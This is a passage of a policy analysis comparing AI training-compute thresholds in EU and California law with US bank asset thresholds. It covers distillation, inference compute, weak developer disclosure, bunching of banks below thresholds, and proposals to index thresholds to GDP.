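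Zhipu AI's models also went from above the European threshold to below it. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold, and that its successor GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10^24. GLM-4.7 scores three points higher than GLM-4.6, which came out less than three months earlier and has the same estimated compute. Some of that gain may come from later training that the estimates leave out.

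Epoch expected the dip at OpenAI to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of training compute, a developer can expand it further only by increasing the total, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. That would restore the upward trend in compute, but not the old relationship between the number of operations and what a model can do.

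### More computation for each answer

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose among them. Suppose it solves a certain problem on 20% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Ten attempts then raise the success rate to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, with no change in training compute.

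Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain why accuracy in earlier experiments rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains require more and more computation. They also describe how AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played far better when it searched through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone.

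Training still matters when models use extra computation to answer questions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that developers once got more from improving a model than from asking a weak one for many answers, because most of the answers were poor. Longer reasoning became worthwhile as models improved. It therefore adds to the capability that training provides, and two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what they can do, depending on how much computation their users use for each answer.

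A single answer still takes far less compute than a training run. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time performs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10^16 operations. Training the same model on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25, as much as 1.5 billion such answers. But a popular service can produce that many answers, and according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the total compute used for answering can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

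None of this extra computation counts towards the legal thresholds. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the European threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's capabilities unless officials interpret the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" quite broadly. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier if the original training run stopped being the main obstacle, which would make it harder for officials to keep watch on a few well-known developers.

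Caputo based part of his argument on reports that larger original runs were bringing disappointing gains. GPT-4.5's results only partly fit those reports. The model improved about as much as expected from its compute, but according to Josh You of Epoch, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Larger original runs still improved models in 2025, but they had become an expensive way to do so.

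### Smaller models taught by larger ones

In distillation, a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, so its developer benefits from the larger model's training without repeating it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

The results depend heavily on the task. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from another developer's Qwen2.5 series, and Epoch AI compares their scores.

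| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics problems but less than half on the other two tests. Ho concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, though probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and can save much more for a narrow skill. He would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of the teacher's abilities. But someone planning harm may need only a narrow skill, so even his cautious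 estimate is a problem for laws concerned with weapons or cyberattacks.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models built through unauthorised distillation may appear comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and pointed to the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1. Across a broad set of tests, Epoch AI finds that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of eight points, or about four months.

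Distillation also makes it unclear what training compute should include. A small model's abilities may come largely from another company's large training run. The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generates it. If regulators counted the generating model's training too, nearly every model trained on a frontier model's answers would exceed the threshold, including some that can do very little.

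### How little developers disclose

Some developers used to publish their training compute. Inflection AI's announcement of Inflection-2, for example, gave a figure of 10^25 operations. Now the leading companies rarely release enough information even for a rough estimate. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, which runs to May 2026, has no compute figures for OpenAI's flagship models from GPT-5.1 on, Anthropic's models from Claude 4 on, or Google's models from Gemini 2.5 on.

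In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. Compute for frontier models had been growing fivefold a year, a rate that would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Either growth has slowed or the larger runs are secret. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the capability index in September, 16 points above GPT-5. Epoch had predicted that the model would take more compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch's public figures don't show whether it did.

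When developers disclose too little about a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores, using the relationship between compute and scores in models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, for which the relationship may be different. These estimates cannot be used to test whether compute tracks capability, because the method already relies on that relationship.

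The better public evidence therefore comes mainly from open models, whose developers publish the parameters and often the amount of training text. Regulators have little advantage over researchers because they also rely on developers' own figures, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that a compute threshold should only be used to decide which models get a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view and adds that lawmakers need a way to update the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is more critical but also accepts compute as a useful preliminary screen.

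This is a good answer to the charge of over-inclusion. If Grok 4 is no more dangerous than a model trained with an eightieth of its compute, a closer look can establish that, and the mistake leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork. The answer works better for light duties than for heavy ones. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be. California broadly follows this principle. Its duties consist mostly of publishing plans and reporting incidents, though it has no official second stage in which the state tests a model.

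The filter handles under-inclusion much worse than over-inclusion, because the second stage can clear harmless models above the threshold but doesn't review dangerous ones below it. If Kimi K2.5 is as capable as its score suggests, a regulator looking only at models above 10^25 operations would have no reason to examine it. The EU can designate a model below the threshold, but this power helps only if officials learn of the model's capabilities in some other way.

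Missing a model like Kimi K2.5 would matter less if regulators had already studied an earlier model with the same abilities. The first model to reach a given capability usually takes more compute to train than later models that match it, so a threshold can catch the first and give governments time to prepare for the rest. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes this argument and suggests that developers and others could use the time to improve safety practices and build defences.

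Models above the threshold may have only a short head start over those below it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations will take 10^25 a year later. Epoch expects frontier capabilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. There is no head start at all if the first model to reach a new capability is below the threshold. By Epoch's estimates, that may already have happened in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than 10^26 operations.

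## What happens just below a line, and just after crossing it?

A company near a threshold can often choose which side to be on. If crossing brings expensive duties all at once, staying slightly smaller may be worth more than the extra business. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls the resulting distortions "cliff" effects. American banks are a good place to look for them, because they publish their size every quarter and the Dodd-Frank Act created several such thresholds on a known date.

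Most of the research concerns the $10 billion threshold, since far more banks are near it than near $50 billion or $100 billion. After 2010, a bank that passed $10 billion had to run yearly stress tests and came under CFPB supervision. It also faced a cap on the fees it charged merchants for debit card payments. The cap reduces revenue, so a bank that avoids crossing $10 billion avoids that loss as well as the paperwork.

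### Why a small cost is enough

In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) model a bank that has to pay more for funding as it grows, so its profit per dollar of assets falls. Suppose a bank's most profitable size is $11 billion, where it earns 1.6% of its assets, or $176 million a year. If it shrinks to just under $10 billion, its funding gets cheaper and its margin rises to about 1.75%, so it still earns about $175.3 million. Shrinking by 9% reduces its profit by only 0.4%.

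This bank would therefore shrink if the duties cost more than about $750,000 a year. A bank whose best size is $12 billion would lose about $2.8 million by shrinking to $10 billion, so if the duties cost $1 million, it would stay above the threshold and pay. Banks therefore cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. When the duties cost more, banks with larger best sizes also shrink, so the amount of bunching gives an estimate of the cost that does not rely on what banks say.

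### Estimates from bank sizes

Alvero and colleagues applied this model to quarterly figures for US banks with more than $1 billion in assets, from 2001 to 2019. Before Dodd-Frank, there were 109 banks between $10 billion and $11 billion for every 100 between $9 billion and $10 billion. Afterwards, there were 42 for every 100. There was no similar change at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the drop.

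They estimate that the duties starting at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of its average yearly profit, and those starting at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. For a $50 billion bank, the total is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Industry surveys give much higher figures for the cost of Dodd-Frank, with 1.8% of yearly profits in one and 9.9% in another.

Banks have a reason to exaggerate compliance costs in surveys, since high estimates help them argue for lighter rules. But bunching may understate those costs, because a fast-growing bank that expects to pass the threshold soon gains little by holding back and may cross even if the duties are expensive. The estimate at $50 billion is also based on few banks.

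The 2018 act offers a check on the method, because bunching should shrink when duties are reduced. After the act, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are based on only a year of data. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, where the cap on debit card fees still applied.

Alvero and colleagues compared the expenses of banks above and below the $10 billion threshold and found almost no increase in costs such as legal fees, data processing and staff. They don't conclude that the rules cost nothing, because banks that would have found the duties expensive could stay below the threshold, and some costs, such as holding more capital, aren't recorded as expenses.

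### Who bears the cost of staying small?

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly, and charged higher rates on commercial loans. This suggests that business borrowers bear part of the cost when their bank avoids a threshold. The paper's event study, which measures how share prices react to news, found that investors expected the act to be more costly for banks above the thresholds.

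Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found that banks slowed their growth below $10 billion, but reached a different conclusion about what they cut. They compared how growth changed after Dodd-Frank at banks near the threshold and at other banks. Banks approaching $10 billion took in deposits more slowly and bought fewer securities, but their small-business lending and loan rates changed no differently from those of other banks. Their return on assets fell, which suggests that shareholders bore more of the cost than borrowers did.

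The two studies may disagree partly because they looked at different loans. According to Ballew and colleagues, the higher rates in the earlier study were on syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to a large company. Neither result is certain. When Ballew and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between banks, their estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

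Both teams describe banks that delay crossing a threshold, but few stay below it permanently. Of 93 banks that reached $8 billion in assets before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

### The pile-up below $100 billion

The 2019 rule moved the main threshold for larger banks from $50 billion to $100 billion. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) looks for bunching at both amounts between 2016 and 2023. Before the rule, about three-quarters of its observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell afterwards, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly, but under the new rule many more were around $90 billion. Weaker bunching appeared below $250 billion, where the rule mostly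 tightens requirements that banks already face.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence at $10 billion. Each bank counts once per quarter, so a single bank that stays at $90 billion for three years supplies twelve observations. Deposits also grew during the pandemic, which could have lifted banks from $80 billion to $90 billion even if none of them were trying to stay below $100 billion. And banks kept growing past the threshold, with five crossing it after the rule and four in the years before.

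Comerica was one of the banks grouped below $100 billion, with $91.3 billion in assets in March 2023. In June of that year, its chief executive, Curtis Farmer, said the bank would probably stay slightly smaller for a time, according to S&P Global. He added that he did not want regulation to be the reason for staying below $100 billion. His statements show why bunching is hard to interpret even when a bank explains itself.

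Bunching shows that some banks would rather give up growth than take on a set of duties. The estimates leave out any benefit to depositors and taxpayers, so they don't establish whether the duties are worthwhile. Slower growth might even be useful. Morgan and Yang, who reported bunching at $10 billion on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016), suggested that it could limit the number of banks too big for a government to let fail.

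### Crossing in one jump

Once a bank accepts that it will cross a threshold, it has a reason to grow well past it, because any fixed cost of compliance is then spread over more assets. Suppose the duties that apply above $100 billion cost $50 million a year whatever the bank's size. That is $500 for every $1 million of assets at a $100 billion bank, but $333 at a $150 billion bank. Buying a competitor is the quickest way to grow from one size to the other.

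Ballew and colleagues found this pattern at the $10 billion threshold. Banks that had slowed their growth below it grew faster as they crossed it, mainly through acquisitions, and the banks they bought were larger and riskier than usual. A rule meant to put riskier banks under closer supervision may therefore have encouraged some of them to take on more risk just as the rule began to apply to them.

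In *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, Marsh and Jacobs (2026) followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010 and were still operating at the end of 2024. Sixty-one of them crossed the threshold.

| Size at the end of 2024 | Typical yearly growth | Typical growth without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| $10 billion to $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
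| Above $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | About 7% |

Without mergers, the 57 banks in the middle row grew barely faster than the banks that stayed small. But this does not prove that the threshold caused the mergers, because banks that buy other banks get bigger and so would be more common above $10 billion even if no duties started there. The study by Ballew and colleagues is better evidence of cause because it compares behaviour before and after the threshold was introduced.

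At the higher thresholds, bankers usually complain of the opposite, that the rules discourage mergers. *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, cites a September 2026 Reuters report that banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past ten years. Seven of those came in 2025, including Fifth Third's $10.9 billion purchase of Comerica. James Stevens, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, told Reuters that raising the thresholds would lead banks to go ahead with deals they had been putting off. Banks say that passing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year.

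The Reuters figures are inconclusive. If the ten years include 2025, the other years averaged about three deals each, so 2025 was a busy year even though the thresholds had not changed. Interest rates, share prices and regulators' willingness to approve mergers also affect the number of deals. The two complaints can both be true, because a $95 billion bank has good reason to avoid buying a $10 billion bank but to consider buying a $60 billion one.

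### New York Community Bank

New York Community Bancorp had $90.1 billion in assets at the end of 2022, shortly after it bought Flagstar Bank. It began preparing almost at once to pass $100 billion, and expected to have some time before it did. In March 2023 Signature Bank failed, two days after SVB. The FDIC chose New York Community to buy a large part of Signature, and within weeks the purchase took the company over the threshold and into the stricter tier, before it was ready.

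On 31 January 2024, New York Community Bancorp (2024) reported a loss of $252 million for the previous quarter. Its chief executive, Thomas Cangemi, said it had crossed the threshold "sooner than anticipated" and now had to speed up its preparations, with a first capital plan due in April. The company had set aside $552 million for bad loans, up from $62 million the quarter before, and it cut its quarterly dividend from 17 cents a share to 5 cents to build up capital. The shares fell 37%, according to American Banker's *New York Community's shares sink 37% amid real estate stress* (2024).

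Preparing for the liquidity rules was also expensive. In one quarter the company borrowed another $6.7 billion from lenders other than depositors so that it could hold more cash. Its interest margin fell from 3.27% to 2.82%, which it attributed largely to this extra liquidity, and its net interest income fell by $142 million. Even if the new rules caused only part of that drop, the cost was far more than the $4.2 million a year that Alvero and colleagues estimated for a $50 billion bank. The two amounts concern different thresholds, though, and New York Community was preparing in a hurry.

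The loan losses are harder to blame on the threshold. The company wrote off $185 million in the quarter, mostly on two loans, and cited weakness in office property and the risk that owners of apartment buildings would struggle to refinance at higher rates. Accounting rules for expected loan losses are the same on both sides of $100 billion, but crossing the line changed which banks the company was compared with. It said its larger reserves brought it into line with Category IV banks. S&P Global (2024) found that banks approaching $100 billion tended to hold thinner reserves than larger ones, though larger banks also make more consumer loans, which need bigger reserves.

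Crossing the threshold may therefore have made the company recognise losses sooner than it otherwise would have. That would count in favour of the stricter tier, but it would also mean shareholders learned about several years of accumulated problems on a single morning.

The company later took the name Flagstar and shrank. At the end of 2025 it had $87.5 billion in assets, 13% less than a year before (Banking Dive, 2026). The bank was reducing its risky property loans, which fell by about a quarter between late 2023 and the end of 2025, so getting below the threshold was probably not its main aim. It also planned to grow to about $95 billion by the end of 2026 and pass $100 billion again in 2027. It had $87.1 billion in March 2026 (Flagstar Bank, 2026) and reported in October that its loans were growing again.

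Flagstar probably never took a Fed stress test while it was in Category IV. Because of the waiting period and the two-year test cycle, a bank that crossed the threshold in 2023 would have faced its first test in 2026. Flagstar came under market pressure in 2024, two years before that test was due. If all of its quarterly asset totals in 2025 were below $100 billion, it had already left the category by 2026.

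### When an AI developer must give notice

A bank's quarterly accounts already show when it is approaching $100 billion in assets, so it does not have to announce this. Because a developer's training compute appears in no public accounts, the law has to specify when the developer must report it.

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies book the chips for large training runs well in advance, so they usually know early that a model will meet the threshold. A company that plans a three-month run of 2 × 10^25 operations should notify the Commission about when it settles the plan, before most of the training. If it plans a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and later decides to add 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the two weeks start with that decision.

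The notice must contain the information that shows the model meets the threshold. The company can use the same notice to argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the company does not give notice and the Commission finds out about the model, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

President Biden's executive order had also covered training runs that were still being planned, but no American law has replaced that part. A company that starts a large enough run in California doesn't have to tell the state, but it must publish a report on the model by the time of release. A smaller frontier developer that kept a model for its own use would never have to publish that report.

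### When changing a model makes a new developer

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company counts as the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the compute used for the original. For an original model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the line is at 2 × 10^25. If the new model poses systemic risk, the new provider has the full set of duties for such models. Otherwise, its duties cover only its changes.

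Few companies that adapt a model will come near this line, since ordinary fine-tuning takes far less compute, as Heim and Koessler found. But a company that ran lengthy reinforcement learning on an open model could reach it.

The line is a fraction of the original model's training compute, so it is higher for larger models. A company that adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations to the model in the example is below the line, although a model trained from scratch with the same compute would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule could also fail to cover gradual changes. If several companies modified a model in turn, and each added 30% to the compute already used, none of them would pass the one-third line.

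A company often cannot work out the fraction because the original developer has not published how much compute it used. Under the guidelines, the company then uses the legal threshold in place of the unknown figure. For a model with systemic risk, the line becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, this is a sixth of the true line, so a company can take on duties it would not have had if the original developer had published its figure.

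California considered a fixed number instead. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That number of operations is 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10^26, so the two approaches give about the same cutoff when the original model was trained with about 10^26 operations. For larger originals, California's number would have been stricter.

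### Have AI developers stayed below a line on purpose?

There is no documented case of a developer limiting a model's training compute, or keeping a company small, to avoid a legal threshold. Toner and Fist expected some avoidance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but also notes that compute is harder to manipulate than other measures of a model.

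Several well-known models are not far below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. This is not clear evidence that developers are staying below the threshold on purpose, even though the pattern resembles the crowd of banks at $90 billion. The estimates are rough, and the Chinese developers' smaller computing budgets would keep their training runs small anyway. OpenAI, which made gpt-oss-120b, had other models well above the threshold, so it gained little by keeping this one small.

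The test that Alvero and colleagues used on banks would not work on AI models. They had accurate sizes for hundreds of banks and years of data from before the thresholds existed. Only a few dozen models have come near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, developers rarely publish their models' compute totals, and the most capable models had barely reached these levels when lawmakers chose them as thresholds. If developers were keeping models just below the thresholds, outsiders would probably not be able to tell.

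Developers also seem to have little incentive so far to stay below the compute threshold. A bank that gives up 9% of its assets may lose less than 1% of its profit, but a developer that cuts its training run may end up with a worse product than its competitors. California's duties are too light to justify that risk. Developers are even less likely to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold, because no company would turn away millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a safety framework. They could more plausibly avoid the compute threshold by undercounting, for instance by leaving out the attempts generated during reinforcement learning, which costs nothing and leaves the model unchanged. Heavier duties, such as the outside evaluations in Anthropic's draft bill, would strengthen the incentive to avoid the thresholds.

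### Delay and visibility

Banks get much more time to adjust than AI developers do, and regulators have much more information about a bank below its threshold than about a developer below its own.

| Threshold | Time between crossing and new duties | What regulators receive just below it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in assets (US banks) | Usually several quarters for the first duties, and up to three years or so for a Fed stress test | Quarterly accounts and the findings of bank examiners |
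| 10^25 operations (EU) | Two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the developer knows it will cross | Technical documentation if they ask for it, and a public summary of the training data |
| 10^26 operations (California) | None for incident reports; until release for the report on the model | Nothing under SB 53 |
| $500 million in revenue (California) | Until the following 1 January | Published reports on new models, and reports of critical incidents |

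The long delay for banks has an obvious drawback when a bank grows quickly, as SVB did, but it is easier to defend when officials can use the time. Examiners can already order a $95 billion bank to fix a problem. Supervisors could watch both SVB and New York Community approach the threshold, even if they did too little about SVB.

A developer can go from far below a compute threshold to far above it in one training run of a few months, and a state official in California may have no earlier filing from the company to compare with. The EU's two-week notice partly makes up for this because it can reach the Commission during training, but it depends on the developer's own forecast of its compute. A developer that expects to finish at 9 × 10^24 operations sends no notice, and the Commission would need to ask for the company's records to check the forecast.

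## How should a fixed number change as banks and models grow?

The effect of a fixed threshold changes as banks and models grow. A bank that only keeps pace with prices and the economy holds more dollars of assets every year, so a fixed asset threshold slowly becomes stricter. A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers' budgets grow, but it also misses more of the capable ones because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations.

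The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. US nominal GDP, the value of everything the country produces at current prices, grew about 6% a year between late 2019 and late 2025. At that rate, GDP would take more than 25 years to grow fivefold.

### Tying bank thresholds to the economy

In January 2026, Bowman's *Modernizing supervision and regulation* argued that banks with steady growth and no change in risk eventually cross asset thresholds and face rules meant for bigger institutions. Her "simple solution" was to adjust the thresholds by nominal GDP. Adjusting a threshold automatically in this way is called indexing. A bank with $90 billion in assets in late 2019 that grew as fast as the economy would have had about $128 billion by late 2025, which would have put it in Category IV even though its size relative to the economy had not changed.

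The argument works best for rules that limit the damage from a bank's failure, since a $100 billion failure does less harm in a larger economy. It works less well for rules meant to reduce the chance of failure, because a bank of any size can misjudge interest rates or lose its depositors, and inflation does not make either less likely.

Risk.net's *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that indexing would raise the thresholds by 41.8%. This matches official figures, which show that nominal GDP rose about 42%, from an annual rate of about $21.9 trillion in the last quarter of 2019, when the tailoring rule took effect, to about $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025.

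| Threshold in the 2019 rules | Now | Raised by 41.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets, Category IV | $100 billion | $142 billion |
| Total assets, Category III | $250 billion | $355 billion |
| Total assets, Category II | $700 billion | $993 billion |
| Other measures that can raise a bank's category | $75 billion | $106 billion |
| Short-term wholesale funding that brings in the 70% LCR | $50 billion | $71 billion |

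The result depends on the index. Consumer prices rose by about 25% over the same period, so a threshold that followed inflation alone would now be about $125 billion. Banks prefer nominal GDP because it also includes real economic growth.

The starting date matters even more. Congress set the original $50 billion threshold in 2010, when nominal GDP was about $15.1 trillion. Indexed to GDP from then, it would have reached about $103 billion by late 2025, almost exactly where the Fed's lowest threshold is now. On that view, the 2019 rule already allowed for the next six years of growth, and raising the threshold another 42% would count that growth twice. Supporters of a higher threshold can reply that Congress raised the number in 2018 because it thought $50 billion had been too low from the start. Indexing cannot settle this disagreement, because it takes as given whatever threshold lawmakers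 chose in the starting year.

### What the Fed has proposed so far

In September 2026 Reuters reported that the Fed was working on a plan to raise the thresholds. According to 证券时报's account of that report, people familiar with the plan said the lowest threshold for some requirements might rise to about $150 billion and the highest to nearly $1 trillion. Three of them expected a proposal before the end of the year.

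The account also gives a more exact figure of $960 billion for the top threshold, which is hard to reconcile with $150 billion for the bottom one. Raising the top threshold from $700 billion to $960 billion is a 37% increase, which would take the bottom threshold from $100 billion to only $137 billion. Raising the bottom threshold to $150 billion is a 50% increase, which would take the top one to $1.05 trillion. Either the $150 billion figure was rounded up considerably, or the Fed was considering more relief for banks near the bottom than they would get from raising both thresholds by the same percentage.

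U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist are the banks closest to $700 billion. A higher threshold would let them grow without reporting liquidity data every day. Western Alliance and Zions could pass $100 billion without taking on all of the current duties, and Pinnacle might shed some it has only just taken on. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026), published by Risk.net, lists American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business among the biggest beneficiaries.

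The Fed can change only some of these thresholds on its own, because Congress requires periodic stress tests for banks with at least $100 billion in assets and enhanced standards for those with at least $250 billion. If the Fed raised its own lower threshold to $150 billion, a bank with $120 billion in assets would no longer have to meet some reporting and liquidity requirements, but it would still have to take the Fed's stress test.

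Bowman returned to the subject on 1 December, in *Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the Fed was still developing its plan to adjust Fed-only thresholds every five years, so it had not issued a proposal by then, 11 months after Bowman first raised the idea.

She and Reuters may not have been describing the same proposal. Her description fits the 2019 tailoring rule, which belongs to the Fed alone, but not the companion rule on capital and liquidity, which the Fed shares with the OCC and the FDIC. The summary of her testimony emphasises small banks and thresholds that nobody has updated in four decades, whereas the tailoring thresholds are seven years old. The summary mentions neither $100 billion nor $700 billion.

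In June, Bowman (2026) had similarly told the House Financial Services Committee that small, low-risk banks were growing into rules designed for much larger ones. Her example was Regulation O, which limits what a bank may lend to its own directors and managers. When members asked about the thresholds for large banks, she said the Fed was working on them, "hopefully in the near future", according to Risk.net's *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*. The five-year mechanism may cover both groups of thresholds, or the Fed may publish two proposals.

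The Fed has already proposed indexing in other rules. The Federal Reserve's list of proposals includes draft changes to Regulation O that would update several old dollar amounts and then index them, with comments due by 4 November. In March it proposed indexing part of the formula for the extra capital that the largest banks must hold. The Federal Reserve's notice describes a one-off correction followed by yearly adjustments for nominal GDP growth.

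Adjusting a threshold every five years instead of every year can put a bank under stricter rules for only a short time. Suppose the threshold is $150 billion, and both the economy and a $130 billion bank grow by 5% a year. The bank reaches $150 billion after about three years and enters the stricter category during the fourth. At the end of the fifth year the threshold rises to $191 billion, and the bank, with $166 billion, can leave. It will have hired staff and built systems for little more than a year of stricter rules. Yearly adjustments would have kept it below the threshold throughout. The threshold would then have changed every year, but few banks would struggle to plan around a change of 5%.

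### Would a higher threshold have let Silicon Valley Bank through?

The most obvious objection to raising the thresholds is that SVB would have been closer to the bottom of the stricter tier. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2021, more than twice the present threshold but only 1.4 times a threshold of $150 billion.

If the threshold had been $150 billion at the time, SVB's four-quarter average would have crossed it in September or December 2021 instead of June. The delay would have been short, but SVB was growing quickly, and its transfer to the large-bank supervisors would probably have happened later too. The first Fed stress test would have been due in 2024 either way.

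This comparison is unfair to indexing, though, because it applies a 2026 threshold to a 2021 bank. A threshold indexed from late 2019 would have been only about $107 billion in June 2021, and SVB would still have crossed it that month.

A fairer comparison uses a bank whose assets were as large relative to GDP in late 2025 as SVB's were at the end of 2021. That bank would have had about $262 billion in assets. Under the existing thresholds, it would be in Category III, with an annual Fed stress test and an LCR of at least 85% of the full requirement. If regulators indexed all the thresholds, it would need $355 billion to reach Category III, so it would be in Category IV, with a stress test every two years and probably no LCR requirement.

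Before SVB failed, its liquidity ratio fell to 73.2% of the full requirement in September 2022, which would have satisfied the 70% version of the rule but not the 85% version. The slow tightening that banks complain about would therefore have given a bank like SVB a liquidity requirement it could not meet. This is an argument against indexing the $250 billion threshold in particular. The levels that Reuters reported concern the bottom and top thresholds, and only Congress can change the $250 billion threshold for enhanced standards.

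### Bills in Congress and rules at the FDIC

A bill to index these numbers has been before Congress since December 2025, when Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (2025). It would adjust thresholds in several banking statutes for past growth in nominal GDP. A month later, he and French Hill, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, included the same idea in a package for community banks, as Banking Dive reported. The committee sent an amended version of Andy Barr's bill to the full House on 25 February 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 6553* (2026).

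The *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026), which has the same date, urges regulators not to wait. It argues that banks are drifting into stricter categories although their risk relative to the banking system has hardly changed, which defeats the purpose of tailoring. Industry groups have asked the Fed for the same thing. In a statement quoted by the ABA Banking Journal, they said indexing would give the Fed time to consider deeper changes to the framework. They presented indexing as a stopgap, though an automatic rule can easily stay in place after the review that was supposed to lead to its replacement.

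The Senate effort started later. Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported on 22 September that Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was introducing a bill to index bank thresholds. The Senate Banking Committee had focused mostly on cryptocurrency until then. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which requires some Democratic support. Williams (2026), in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, described the same obstacle for a wider set of banking measures that the House passed in July.

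The FDIC has gone further than Congress or the Fed. Its final rule raises and indexes more than 20 thresholds, according to KPMG. The rule doubles the size at which a bank must file audited accounts and raises the threshold for a formal assessment of internal controls from $1 billion to $5 billion. The FDIC adjusts these amounts with consumer prices, not GDP.

Inflation explains only some of these increases. The $1 billion threshold for internal controls dated from 2005, and consumer prices have risen by about 65% since then, so inflation alone would have raised it to about $1.65 billion. The rest of the increase to $5 billion was a decision to regulate fewer banks. The indexing clause will make later changes small and predictable, but this first increase was much larger than any the index is likely to produce for decades.

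In June 2026 the FDIC also proposed raising the size at which an insured bank must file a resolution plan, as S&P Global reported. The proposal would cut the information in each plan by more than half and lengthen the time between plans.

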